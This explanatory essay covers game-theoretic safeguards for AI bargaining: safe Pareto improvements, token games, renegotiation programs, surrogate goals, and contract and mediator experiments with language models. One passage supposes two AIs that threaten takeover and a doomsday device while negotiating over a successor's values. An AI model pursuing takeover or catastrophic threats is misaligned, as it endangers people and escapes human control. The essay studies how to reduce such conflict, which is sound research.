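The argument assumes, first, that representatives never choose a *strictly dominated* action, and that removing such an action doesn't change how they play. An action is strictly dominated if some other action is better for the player whatever the other side does. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that this assumption becomes implausible if the representatives can make further binding promises or meet repeatedly. For instance, cooperation is dominated in the Prisoner's Dilemma, yet programs that read each other's code can cooperate.

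The other assumption is that representatives play games with the same structure in the same way. Two games have the same structure, or are *isomorphic*, if multiplying each player's utilities in one game by a positive number and adding a constant gives that player's utilities in the other. This rescaling, like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, changes the numbers but not which outcomes, or gambles over outcomes, a player prefers.

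To show that the assumptions are compatible, Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine that each representative has a book with one page for every possible game structure and a recommended move on each page. A representative strikes out the dominated actions, finds the page for the structure that remains and follows it. The advice may be terrible, leading both representatives to demand the desert. The argument still works because each book gives the same advice for the new game as for the old one.

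Real players may also care about things that the numbers leave out, such as whether an option's name or position makes it a focal point. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that such context should count as part of the game. Language models might violate the second assumption in another way. The models in *GT-HarmBench* seemed more cautious when a crash would be catastrophic. If a model responds to how terrible a crash sounds, rather than to how it compares with the other outcomes, it might take more risks once the crash became milder, and the improvement would then no longer be safe.

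The same reasoning can help an outsider who decides which game others will play, such as the designer of a marketplace for AI agents. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) study how such an outsider could compare games without predicting which equilibrium the players will reach.

### Moves on slips of paper

The arrangement for the desert works only if each country can verify that the other's negotiators treat a harmless quarrel as a war. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, object that this requires seeing clearly how the negotiators make decisions, which seems impossible when the negotiators are people. They look for promises that others can check afterwards from what the players did. Courts could enforce such promises, or the players might keep them to protect their reputations.

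One such promise uses a *token game*. The players write their moves on slips of paper and reveal them at the same time. The moves mean nothing by themselves, but the players have bound themselves to act in the real game according to what is written on the slips.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken in which player B has an extra option to concede.

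| Chicken with Concede | B dares | B swerves | B concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **A swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

B always does better by swerving than by conceding, so B would never concede by default. But the two players' payoffs total 8 when B concedes and at most 6 otherwise. The token game makes use of B's option to concede.

| Token game | B writes "dare" | B writes "swerve" |
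|---|---|---|
| **A writes "dare"** | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| **A writes "swerve"** | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

Every payoff *v* from the original game, leaving out the column where B concedes, has become 0.5*v* + 2.5. The players produce the new payoffs as follows:

- If only A writes "dare", then A dares, B concedes and A pays B 3. That turns 8 and 0 into 5 and 3.
- If only B writes "dare", B concedes and A pays B 5.
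- If both write "swerve", B concedes and A pays B 4.
- If both write "dare", they draw lots. They really crash with probability 5/12 and both swerve with probability 7/12, which is worth 5/12 × (−9) + 7/12 × 3 = −2 to each.

The token game gives A no reason to change its move, whatever A believes about B. Let *q* be the chance that B dares. In the original game, daring is worth 5 − 14*q* to A and swerving is worth 3 − 2*q*. In the token game, daring is worth 5 − 7*q* and swerving is worth 4 − *q*. In both games, A should dare if *q* is below one sixth. For every combination of moves, A does at least as well in the token game as in the original.

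The players keep some risk of a real crash because removing it could leave one of them worse off. Suppose they agreed that two "dare" slips would give them 4 each. Each player would then do better by writing "dare" whatever the other wrote, so both would write it and get 4. A player who would otherwise have dared alone and got 5 would be worse off. The negotiators in the desert could eliminate the war completely only because they still acted as if it would happen.

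Some token games need no payments. In the 2025 paper, two countries dispute part of a sea route that melting ice has opened. Each could also claim the whole route, including the other's waters, but the resulting outrage makes this a bad idea, so neither would do it by default. If both did, with one sending its navy and the other only making an announcement, the payoffs would be 8 and −1. In the token game, a country that would have won the disputed part by 5 to 0 still gets 5, while the loser gets 2. They produce this with a lottery between 8 and −1, with probability 2/3, and the reverse, with probability 1/3. A naval clash, originally worth −10 to each, improves to −4 by the formula that Sauerberg and Oesterheld use, 0.6*v* + 2. (Their table has −5.5, which doesn't fit the formula.)

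The players could also promise not to take certain actions, which is easier to check than a lottery. But Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that deciding whether any such promise would be an SPI is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast for every large game. If token games can use lotteries, a computer can quickly decide whether a suitable token game exists.

### Paying, burning and betting

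Payments can help even when the players have no neglected option to exploit. Suppose B can't concede, and daring alone is worth 6 to A but only 5 to B. The players' combined payoff is now highest, at 7, when A dares and B swerves. If the slips say that B dares and A swerves, the players can do the reverse and have A pay B 4. B gets 5, as it would have anyway, and A gets 2 instead of 1. In the best token game for this dispute, each of A's payoffs *v* becomes 0.8*v* + 1.2, so A's payoff from a crash rises from −9 to −6. B's payoffs stay the same.

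Sometimes an SPI requires the players to destroy something. In one of Sauerberg and Oesterheld's games, an outcome gives A 4 and B 0. The SPI has to raise A's payoff to 5 and leave B's at 0, because any increase for B would change the structure of B's choices. The players can't give A more without also giving B more, so they agree on an outcome worth 5 to each, and B burns its 5. A gains 1, and B still ends up with 0. In two-player games where no token game can produce an SPI without burning or payments, adding money burning can help only one of the players.

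Instead of burning utility, the players can sell it in advance to an outsider. The outsider can't be anyone they care about, because that would change the structure too. Take the symmetric version of Chicken, in which each player gets −9 if they crash and 3 if both swerve. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. The players agree that if both slips say "dare", both will actually swerve, which gives them 3 each, and each will then transfer 12 to the outsider. Both end up with −9, as they would have after a crash, but the outsider receives 24.

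Before the game, the players sell the right to this payment to an *outside bettor*. In the equilibrium where both players randomise, each dares one time in six. A bettor who expects this sees a 1 in 36 chance of receiving 24, so the right is worth 2/3. If the players sell it for 2/3 and split the money, each gains 1/3 whatever happens. Their expected joint welfare rises from 16/3 to 6, the highest possible in this game.

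The two AIs could do the same with the data centre. If both lock in a demand for 60 racks, each keeps 30, which is what it would expect from a fight, and the bettor gets the 40 racks that the fight would have ruined. If each AI independently locks in half the time, both do so a quarter of the time, so the right to those 40 racks is worth 10 racks on average. Selling that right for 10 racks raises the AIs' joint average from 90 racks to 100.

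The bettor takes an ordinary gamble and could lose money, but the players need no opinion about the odds because any price above zero makes them better off. The scheme is safe only if the sale doesn't affect how they play. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore assume that the players make no other commitments before the sale, since they could otherwise raise the price by promising to be reckless. The players also mustn't learn from the price what the bettor expects, so they can leave the money with a third party until after the game. The bettor must also have no influence over the players, which could be hard to guarantee, since someone who receives 40 racks if two AIs clash has a reason to provoke them. If no outsider is willing to bet, two separate pairs of players could swap these rights with each other.

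### How often is an improvement available?

Payments between the two AIs wouldn't have been enough at the data centre. In three of the four outcomes, the AIs already share all 100 racks. One side could gain only if the other lost, so those outcomes have to stay as they are. They give A 40, 50 or 60 racks, and multiplying by one number and adding another can leave all three values unchanged only if it leaves every value unchanged. The fourth outcome, the fight, must therefore remain as damaging as it was.

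A token game with payments can always produce an SPI if none of the outcomes the players might reach has the highest possible total payoff. If some do, an SPI requires that one player get the same payoff in all the outcomes with the highest total, and this must be that player's best or worst payoff but not its only one. An outside bettor can help in many more games. If the bettor thinks every outcome the players might reach is possible, an SPI exists unless all of those outcomes already have the highest total.

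To measure how often the other methods work, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 350,000 two-player games, 50,000 of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. They drew each payoff at random between 0 and 1. To estimate the gains, they removed dominated actions and treated every remaining outcome as equally likely.

| Method | Games with an SPI | Games where both sides can gain | Average joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
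| **Agreeing on one outcome** | 7.5% | 7.5% | 0.044 |
| **Agreeing on one outcome, with payments** | 10.1% | 10.1% | 0.050 |
| **New instructions to representatives** | 6.4% | 6.4% | 0.042 |
| **New instructions, with payments** | 12.1% | 12.1% | 0.053 |
| **Token game** | 9.0% | 8.0% | 0.046 |
| **Token game, with money burning** | 10.6% | 8.0% | 0.049 |
| **Token game, with payments** | 46.3% | 13.3% | 0.151 |

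Token games with payments work in far more games than the other methods do, but in 71% of those games only one side can gain. Among games where both sides can gain, they work in barely more than new instructions with payments do. A player with nothing to gain may still agree, since it has nothing to lose, but it has little reason to make an effort.

The average gains seem to count games without an SPI as zero. If so, when an SPI exists, a token game adds about 0.33 to the players' joint payoff with payments and about 0.51 without them. Payments therefore seem to make an SPI possible in many more games, but ones where there is less to gain.

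More games have an SPI if the players also rule out any action that does worse than some random mixture of other actions. The share rises from 46.3% to 51.6% for token games with payments, and from 10.6% to 16.4% for token games with money burning.

Random games may be a poor guide to real disputes. When payoffs are random, two outcomes almost never have exactly the same total. In a dispute over a fixed prize they routinely do, since every way of dividing 100 racks adds up to 100. Payments can then be useless, as in the data centre example, so 46% could be much too high for such disputes. But random games seldom have an outcome that is terrible for everyone, such as war, so the gains from an SPI in a real dispute could be larger. The experiment also involved no actual play, so it shows how often an SPI exists if the two assumptions hold, but not whether people or AI systems would treat a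 token game like the original.

### Keeping the demands and changing the war

A token game has to preserve the reasons for every move because the players haven't moved yet. If they could prove what they would have done, they could skip the token game and replace any wasteful outcome with a better one. The 2025 paper shows that an SPI then exists whenever the players might reach an outcome that could be replaced by another outcome, or a lottery over outcomes, that is better for one side and no worse for the other. People can rarely prove what they would have done, although someone who has publicly promised to follow a forthcoming recommendation might come close. This could be easier to prove for a program that others can read.

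*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) uses this idea to design *renegotiation programs*. Each one contains a default program that bargains as its principal would have wanted without renegotiation. The renegotiation program first checks whether the other side's program can renegotiate too. If so, it works out what would happen if the two defaults played each other. If the result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise, they stick to their defaults.

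Suppose two AI assistants are scheduling a meeting for their principals, A and B. The first slot is worth 3 to A and 1 to B, the second is worth 1 to A and 3 to B, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, the meeting doesn't happen and both principals get 0. This is the result if each assistant's default program always chooses its own principal's favourite slot. Renegotiation programs could detect the clash and move the meeting to the third slot. Both principals would then get 1 instead of 0, without either side accepting the other's idea of a fair time.

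The Center on Long-Term Risk gives a more alarming example. Two AIs, A and B, are negotiating over which values to build into a more powerful successor, and each will try to take over if they can't agree. A demands a 50% share for its values. B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130%, so B sets off the device.

If both AIs use renegotiation programs, A still demands 50% and B still demands 80%. But when the demands clash, both programs propose that the AIs fight for control without doomsday devices. A takeover fight is a bad outcome, but both AIs prefer it to the use of a doomsday device. They can agree to this without agreeing on who deserves what. Neither has lowered its demand, so neither has become easier to exploit.

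The AIs could go further and replace the fight with a simulation of it. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls this *simulated conflict*. The parties bargain as they otherwise would, but if they fail to agree, they accept the result of a simulated war. Single combat between champions is an old version of this. DiGiovanni and colleagues mention a simpler version, a lottery that gives A the disputed territory with the same probability that A would have won the war. At the data centre, the AIs would toss a coin for all 100 racks and destroy none.

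Parties who can't agree on the odds for a lottery can still agree to a simulation, as long as they trust it to be accurate. In the example based on Goldstein's argument, each side puts its chance of winning at 80% and values a real war at 64, so no split of the prize, which is worth 100, can satisfy both. A simulated war for the undamaged prize is worth 80 to each side, so both can accept it without changing their minds about who would win.

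An accurate simulation would require each side to reveal its real strength, perhaps in a sealed computing environment like the one Di Giovanni and Clifton propose. The loser would still have its real weapons, so it would have to commit beforehand to accepting the result, as with the coin toss for the holy site. And because a simulated war destroys nothing, both sides would fear it less and could be tempted to demand more.

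## Would self-interested agents adopt these safeguards?

An AI can have a good reason to refuse an arrangement that looks better for everyone. In the dispute over the data centre, suppose A, the hospital's AI, plans to lock in a demand for 60 racks. It expects B, the flood agency's AI, to give way and take 40 four times in five, and to lock in its own demand for 60 otherwise. As a fight is worth 30 racks to each, A expects

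0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 30 = 54.

Suppose they could agree to toss a coin for all 100 racks whenever their demands clash. If neither changed its demands, both would be at least as well off, because each would get an average of 50 racks from a clash instead of 30. But once A had locked in its demand, B would get 40 by giving way and an average of 50 from the toss, so it would stop giving way. A would then get 50 instead of 54, so it would refuse the coin toss even though the toss would save 40 racks in every clash.

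A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is safe only if the parties' original strategies stay the same. It doesn't guarantee that they will keep those strategies once they know about the SPI.

### Three reasons to refuse

In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026), DiGiovanni describes three risks that could make an agent refuse these safeguards. One is that a partner who also adopts them will bargain harder, as B does above.

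A party that stays out may also bargain harder. Suppose B rejects the coin toss, so a clash still means a fight, but B takes A's interest in the toss as a sign that A is afraid of fighting. If B now gives way only half the time, A can expect just 45 racks, fewer than if it had never mentioned the toss.

The two sides may also insist on different improvements. A might propose a fair coin toss, while B, which thinks it would probably win a fight, insists on a lottery that gives it the racks 65% of the time. Both sides prefer either lottery to a fight, but they still fight if neither accepts the other's proposal. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the *SPI selection problem*, and it recreates the bargaining problem that the improvement was meant to avoid.

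A could protect itself against B bargaining harder by joining only if B demands no more than it would have otherwise. But this doesn't protect A if B stays out, and it doesn't settle which lottery to use.

### When agents would choose to renegotiate

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that agents who hold certain beliefs would still adopt a limited safeguard. They study renegotiation programs, like the ones that moved the clashing meeting to a third slot. The two sides know each other's payoffs and submit their programs at the same time. Each chooses the program it expects to do best against those the other might submit, but its expectations may be wrong.

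The sides can therefore still fight. Suppose A expects B's program to demand 60 racks but settle for 40 against a program that always demands 60. A's best choice is then a program that always demands 60. If B expects the same of A, both choose programs that always demand 60, and they fight.

Each side does at least as well by turning its program into a renegotiation program, since the switch changes the result only when both sides propose the same improvement. This assumes that nobody treats a program worse just for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that a side which expects to do equally well either way will choose to renegotiate.

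To make a match more likely, each program can announce a set of outcomes it would accept instead of the fight. If the two sets overlap, a rule fixed in advance picks an outcome from the overlap. The sides could disagree about this rule too, but DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that they have little reason to, because they could reach the same outcomes under a different rule by announcing different sets.

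### A fallback that doesn't reward refusal

The sets still need to overlap. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, both sides will accept a fallback at least as good as the *Pareto meet minimum*. The Pareto meet minimum gives each side the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome, one where nobody could gain without somebody else losing.

Suppose the only efficient deals for the data centre are 50/50, 60/40 and 40/60. The least either side would get from these deals is 40 racks, by conceding fully to the other's demand. The AIs could reach the Pareto meet minimum by taking 40 racks each and leaving 20 switched off. The table shows why this waste could make sense by comparing what B would get with different fallbacks if A has already locked in its demand for 60.

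| If the demands clash | B gives way | B locks in 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **They fight** | 40 | 30 |
| **Each takes 40 and 20 stay off** | 40 | 40 |
| **Each takes 50** | 40 | 50 |

B gains ten racks by refusing to give way if the fallback is an even split, but nothing if the fallback is 40 racks each. With the second fallback, A's offer therefore doesn't give B a reason to refuse a demand it knows A has made.

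A can also accept outcomes in which B gets 40 and A gets more than 40, and B can accept the reverse. The two sets then overlap at 40 each. If A also accepted the even split, B would have a reason to stop accepting the outcomes that A likes better, to leave only the even split. Similarly, A's set has to depend on B's program, because if A always accepted 40 each, the rule might pick that outcome even when B would have agreed to something better for A.

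The theorem needs two further assumptions. First, if the only outcomes added are at least as good for everyone as the rule's original choice, its new choice must not be worse for anyone. Second, each side must be certain that its fallback won't lead the other to withdraw offers.

More rounds of renegotiation don't guarantee much more than the Pareto meet minimum. DiGiovanni and colleagues construct a case in which both sides have to improve the outcome in every round but still end up barely above that minimum. Each side expects the other to give in almost completely in the last round, so it concedes only a little at a time.

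The guarantee also gives each AI only as much as it would get by surrendering completely. If the AIs could divide the 100 racks in any way, one efficient deal would give A everything and another would give B everything. The Pareto meet minimum would then be zero for each, and the guarantee would be useless because each expects 30 racks from a fight. But if the fight also led to network attacks that harmed each side as much as losing 200 racks, it would be worth −170 to each, and a guarantee of zero would prevent most of the damage. The theorem therefore protects against conflicts that are worse for the loser than giving in, such as the one with the doomsday device, but not against every wasteful fight.

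### A flaw in the program

The fallback of 40 racks neither rewards nor punishes B for refusing. Without a fallback, B should lock in a demand for 60 only if it thinks the chance *q* that A has locked in is below 50%. With the fallback, locking in is worth 60 − 20*q* to B and staying flexible is worth 50 − 10*q*, so B should lock in unless it is certain that A has done so. This is an example of *moral hazard*, in which people who are insured against a loss take less care to avoid it.

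A similar problem affects the programs in the theorem. The Center on Long-Term Risk says that DiGiovanni and colleagues' second algorithm, which uses sets of outcomes, needs reworking because it offers the fallback to any rival that uses the same kind of program. Suppose B would have accepted an even split to avoid a fight. If A's program offers B a fallback of 40 racks anyway, B can refuse the even split and hold out for 60, because it will still get 40 rather than 30 if this fails.

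This makes the theorem's assumption that B won't react this way harder to believe, though it doesn't refute the theorem. The proposed repair is for A to offer the fallback only if B bargains no harder than it would have without the offer. If B withdrew the even split, it would then lose the fallback too. The Center thinks this repair looks straightforward but hasn't yet confirmed formally that it works.

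Even a conditional offer may not stop B from demanding more if B doesn't look closely at A's program. B might use a crude rule, such as demanding more from anyone who uses SPIs, to keep others from exploiting its reactions to the details. The offer also works only if each side can verify what the other's program would have done in situations that never arise. This may be possible with short programs but is much harder with an AI whose workings nobody fully understands.

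Real AIs also may not commit at the same moment. Based on its unpublished work, the Center says the core of the argument doesn't seem to depend on simultaneous commitment, but it wants to check more carefully because an AI that announces its commitment first may change what the other chooses.

### Would it have demanded as much?

Before A and B agree to an SPI, each will want to know that its agreement won't lead the other to demand more. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two ways to make this requirement precise.

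An agent satisfies *participation independence* if it makes the same demands it would have made if the other side hadn't taken part. It satisfies *foreknowledge independence* if it makes the same demands it would have made if it had known beforehand that the other side wouldn't take part.

A fallback can make an agent more willing to lock in its demand. Suppose B thinks there is a 60% chance that A has locked in its demand. Without a fallback, B expects 42 racks from locking in and 44 from staying flexible, so it stays flexible. If B expects both sides to use a fallback that gives each of them 40 racks, it expects 48 from locking in, so it locks in.

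If B does this before it learns whether A will take part, and demands 60 either way, it satisfies participation independence, so A is no worse off by joining than by staying out. But B violates foreknowledge independence, because it would have stayed flexible if it had known that A wouldn't join. If A has locked in its own demand and doesn't join, the two will fight because B gave up its flexibility in the hope of a safeguard.

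In the theorem's setting, participation independence holds automatically, because the sides choose their programs independently and a renegotiation program keeps its original demand. This and the assumptions about beliefs are enough for both sides to prefer the safeguard. The Center is less sure whether foreknowledge independence is also necessary. The clearest advantage of foreknowledge independence is that it prevents the fight in the last example, since a developer who gave its AI an SPI wouldn't make conflict more likely with rivals that refuse to use one.

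### Why a surrogate goal may have to come first

The order of decisions matters especially for surrogate goals. If the hospital sets its AI's policy on extortion before adding the surrogate goal, it expects failed threats to do no damage, so it has the same reason as the merchant in Kovarik's example to order its AI to resist.

An AI that already has the surrogate goal when it sets the policy still regards a failed threat as bad for it, so it has no such reason. This is why the Center on Long-Term Risk thinks a surrogate goal may work only if an AI adopts it before making any other bargaining commitments. Rivals might also find it easier to trust full delegation to such an AI, because they could check the change in its goals instead of working out how it would have behaved without that change.

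However, moving the surrogate goal to the start may not be enough. In a remark that the Center quotes, Oesterheld worries about someone who expects to hand over their affairs in 20 years to an AI with a surrogate goal. If expecting this protection changes many of their decisions in the meantime, including how they train their AI systems, the AI may inherit a tougher bargaining position than it would have chosen itself.

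### Better than which alternative?

Oesterheld has also identified what the Center calls a *justification gap*. An SPI may improve on how agents would bargain by default, but that doesn't show it is better than every other strategy they could choose.

In the dispute over the desert, a country gets 2 if it alone demands the territory, 0 if only the other does, and 1 if neither does. War is worth −3 to each, and the SPI replaces it with an outcome worth 1 to each. Suppose country A's negotiators would demand the desert half the time, and A's parliament expects B's to do so one time in ten. By default, A can expect

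0.5 × (0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3) + 0.5 × (0.9 × 1) = 1.2.

With the SPI, this rises to 1.4. But if A's parliament rejected the SPI and ordered its negotiators always to demand the desert, it could expect 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5, provided B's negotiators didn't change their behaviour. The SPI is better than A's default, but A still has a reason to refuse it. (If B's parliament thinks the same way about A, both countries may choose the tougher instructions and go to war.)

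Renegotiation programs are one attempt to address this problem. They don't require a particular default, so A could put its tougher instructions inside a renegotiation program and still replace a war with a better outcome. But the programs guarantee an improvement only if both sides use them, and whether each side would do so again depends on what it believes about the other.

### How the option could disappear

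AIs might lose the chance to use SPIs before they understand them. An early AI could bind its successor to carry out every threat, and the successor then couldn't accept a lottery instead of a war. A developer's ban on changing values without human approval could also stop an AI from adopting a surrogate goal.

Other mistakes would leave an AI able to adopt a safeguard but remove its reason to do so. If surrogate goals have to come before other commitments, an AI that makes its demands first may not be trusted if it adopts a surrogate goal later. Waiting could also be a mistake if SPIs are harder to agree on once one side has moved. Advice to avoid all early commitments could therefore backfire by delaying the commitments that make an SPI possible.

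The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to collect scenarios like these and may turn them into a short checklist for developers and AIs. It admits that a checklist wouldn't help much if most of the danger came from a general race to commit, or if knowing about SPIs were enough to prevent the mistakes.

### What tests of current models have found

The Center also wants to test whether language models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer ones, overlook an SPI when it would clearly help, or misunderstand what an SPI is. It would also test whether models are overconfident about questions that experts still dispute, or make high-stakes decisions without using the available time and tools to learn about alternatives. It plans to begin with conversations and move on to negotiations between AI agents, including simulated international crises.

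The results so far are limited. The agenda reports that, in the Center's own experience, current models are mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs even when given a lot of background material, though they help with some conceptual tasks. It gives no failure rates or comparison with people. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes a workflow for the tests and next steps, and gives a rough idea of which answers count as unambiguously bad.

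The Center expects that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and it doesn't know how well evidence from them will carry over to more capable future AIs. If it learns little from the tests, it intends to put more effort into theory and into preparing AI assistants to do the research.

### Won't capable AIs work this out for themselves?

An AI powerful enough to start a catastrophic war might be clever enough to see that a simulated war is better than a real one. The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts that AIs will probably use SPIs without help, but doesn't consider this overwhelmingly likely. An AI that is skilled at science or programming may not reason carefully about unfamiliar kinds of bargaining, and a capable AI may inherit commitments from a less capable one. AIs might also adopt SPIs only after the first serious conflicts have begun.

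This is a good reply to the claim that nobody needs to do anything now, but it doesn't show that people must solve every open question themselves. The Center hopes to leave many of those questions to AI research assistants, including how an AI's decision theory affects its willingness to use SPIs. It is developing a benchmark to learn which parts of the research it can safely delegate, since plausible arguments about bargaining can contain mistakes that are hard to spot.

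It therefore recommends only that AI companies preserve the option of using SPIs where this takes little effort, for example by adding an exception to a rule or including good material on SPIs in the training data. It doesn't recommend expensive or far-reaching changes to how they train their models.

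## What can contracts, mediators and developers' agreements do?

Two self-interested AIs can both have good reason to cooperate if something outside them changes what each gains from cooperating. Take a Prisoner's Dilemma with slightly different payoffs from the earlier one.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose both sign a *contract* under which anyone who defects alone pays the other 1.5. If B cooperates, A now gets 2 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 1.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A therefore cooperates either way, and so does B. Any payment above 1 has this effect, and if both players are rational, neither has to pay it.

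The contract takes effect only if both players accept it. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites Jackson and Wilkie's result that payments each player promises separately don't produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

A *mediator* is a third party that plays on behalf of anyone who asks it to, by a rule that everyone knows in advance. If both players delegate to it, it cooperates for both. If only one does, it defects for that player. Delegating is then worth 2 against another delegator, while defecting independently is worth 1. Against a player who doesn't delegate, the two choices give the same result, so a player never does worse by delegating than by defecting. (This is much like the program that cooperates only with its own copy, except that neither player has to read the other's code.)

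*Repetition* can sustain cooperation without a third party. Suppose there is an 80% chance of another round after each one, and each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. The game lasts five rounds on average, so players who keep cooperating get 2 per round, for an expected total of 10. A player who defects at once gets 3 in the first round and 1 in each later round, of which there are four on average, for an expected total of 7. With these payoffs, cooperation is worthwhile if the chance of another round is at least 50%.

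*Reputation* extends this to players who keep changing partners, provided that each new partner can see their record. But a record of defection can be ambiguous, because the player may have been greedy or may have been punishing a cheat. An observer can tell which only by knowing what the player's partner had done before.

### What six models did

Tewolde and colleagues compared these arrangements using six language models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, the older GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points, tried every combination of models three times, and collected more than 50,000 decisions.

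The models played the Prisoner's Dilemma above and three other games:

- **Public Goods.** Three players decide whether to contribute to a pot, which grows by half before all three share it equally.
- **Traveler's Dilemma.** Two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. Both get the lower price, but the cheaper seller gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less.
- **Trust.** An investor decides whether to hand over more money, and a partner decides whether to share the returns.

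For mediators and contracts, every model proposed a design, and the players voted for the designs they approved of. They then played under the winning design, though a contract took effect only if every player accepted it.

In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates fully.

| Arrangement | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.07 | 0.02 |
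| **Repetition** | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **Reputation, with the partner's record** | 0.32 | – |
| **Reputation, with records of earlier partners too** | 0.23 | – |
| **Mediator** | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contract** | 0.80 | 1.00 |

With no arrangement in place, the newer models defected almost every time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the Public Goods game, where it contributed about 20% of the time.

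The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to whichever models score best. Without any arrangement, the more cooperative models died out and everyone's payoff fell. With repetition, mediators or contracts, selection led to almost complete cooperation. (The method doesn't work for reputation, where partners change every round.)

Cooperation fell sharply when partners changed. In the Traveler's Dilemma, repeated play with the same partner achieved 36% of the possible gain, while the two versions of reputation, in which partners changed, achieved 4% and 2%. Models that could see a partner's record cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. The extra records lowered the average score, though in theory they should help, perhaps because the models handle long histories badly. This is a concern for AI agents that will often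 deal with strangers.

These differences come from how the models played. Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under all four arrangements, though for repetition and reputation this requires that another round be likely enough. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium. Contracts did better than mediators mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the winning mediator, and the gap disappeared after selection. The ranking of the arrangements might be different with newer models.

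### A contract still needs terms

Each of the four games has an obvious goal, an outcome that gives every player the same payoff and leaves all of them better off than mutual defection, so the players know what a good contract should make them do. The dispute over the data centre has no outcome that both AIs would name as the goal. A contract could enforce a 60/40 split as easily as a 40/60 split, so the hospital's AI and the flood agency's AI could fight over the contract instead of the racks. If each voted only for its own proposal and a coin toss broke the tie, the loser could still refuse to sign.

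Contracts divided the gains unevenly even in *CoopEval*. Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14 on average, more than it would have got if everyone had cooperated, while Claude scored 0.56. In the Public Goods game, Claude averaged 0.85, less than the 1 point it would have had if nobody had contributed. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. Claude's results varied widely between runs, and the experiment wasn't designed to study bargaining, so this is only weak evidence that a model can cooperate well but still fail to get its share.

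In an older benchmark, GovSim, models did have to decide how much each should take. Hammond and colleagues report that 15 models managed a shared lake, a common pasture and a limit on pollution, and that even the most advanced ones used up the resource in nearly half of the runs. The models had no binding contract, so the result shows how hard the problem is without one, but not whether a contract would solve it.

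### Could developers agree first?

Torges argues that developers may find it easier to agree now than their AIs would later, because developers know less. Suppose the makers of two AIs have to choose a common rule for dividing disputed resources. If neither knows which rule would favour its own AI, each will care mainly about having the same rule as the other. More capable AIs could tell which rule would favour them, so they would be more likely to fight over the choice. Torges adds that people tend to care more about avoiding a disaster than about securing the largest gain.

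This is plausible but untested, and the advantage may not last. As developers get better forecasts, perhaps from their own AIs, they will find it easier to tell which rule suits them.

Developers could build one joint system or separate, compatible systems. A joint system would not have to bargain with rival systems from the participating developers, and a developer would find it hard to back out. But the developers would first have to agree on whose goals the system should pursue and who should control it, and pooling their resources might speed up AI development.

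To make separate systems compatible, developers could agree on how to reward them in training, which opponents to train them against, or what instructions to give the people who supervise them. They could also all use the same bargaining component.

Torges thinks that a joint system would probably be better for the world, but that developers may prefer separate, compatible ones because merging two teams is hard. He knows of no case of rivals merging their projects just to solve a coordination problem. Countries built Concorde and the particle physics laboratory CERN together mainly to share the cost.

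An agreement on compatible features, like an agreement to drive on the right, needs little outside enforcement, because nobody gains by switching once everyone else complies. Reaching the agreement is difficult because each side has a reason to hold out for the version it prefers.

Suppose standard X is worth 3 per release to developer A and 2 to developer B, standard Y is worth 2 to A and 3 to B, and both get nothing if they use different standards. If B has adopted Y, A can follow and get 2 per release. If A insists on X instead, it loses 2 on this release but gains an extra 1 on each later release once B gives in. A therefore comes out ahead if B switches at the next release and there are more than two later releases. But B may hold out too, expecting A to give in, and until one of them does, the AIs they release can't bargain safely with each other.

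Torges concludes that coordination is close to certain only when one developer is clearly ahead, because the others will then adapt to its choice. But that leader may be so powerful that it hardly needs their cooperation. Testing each new AI against existing ones before release would also encourage later developers to adapt, but it would give every developer a reason to rush to release first.

### Names and deposits

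AIs will still meet in situations that their developers didn't foresee. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare the problem to road safety, which depends on traffic lights and speed cameras as well as on well-trained drivers. They propose shared systems outside the agents that would help the agents identify each other, make deals and undo mistakes.

Reputation is useless if an agent that cheats can return under a new name. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest linking an agent to a person or company, as a number plate links a car to its owner. The link could stay confidential unless something went wrong. Because an AI agent isn't a legal person, the link would also give the other side somebody to sue.

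Agents could use *escrow*, in which a third party holds money until both sides have kept their promises. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, each player could deposit 1.5, and the escrow service would give a lone defector's deposit to the other player. A *smart contract*, a program that runs on a blockchain, can make such payments automatically. But it can act only on digital data, so an agreement about the condition of a building would still need a trustworthy inspector. A commitment that exists only inside an AI is weaker still, because its user can escape it by switching the AI off.

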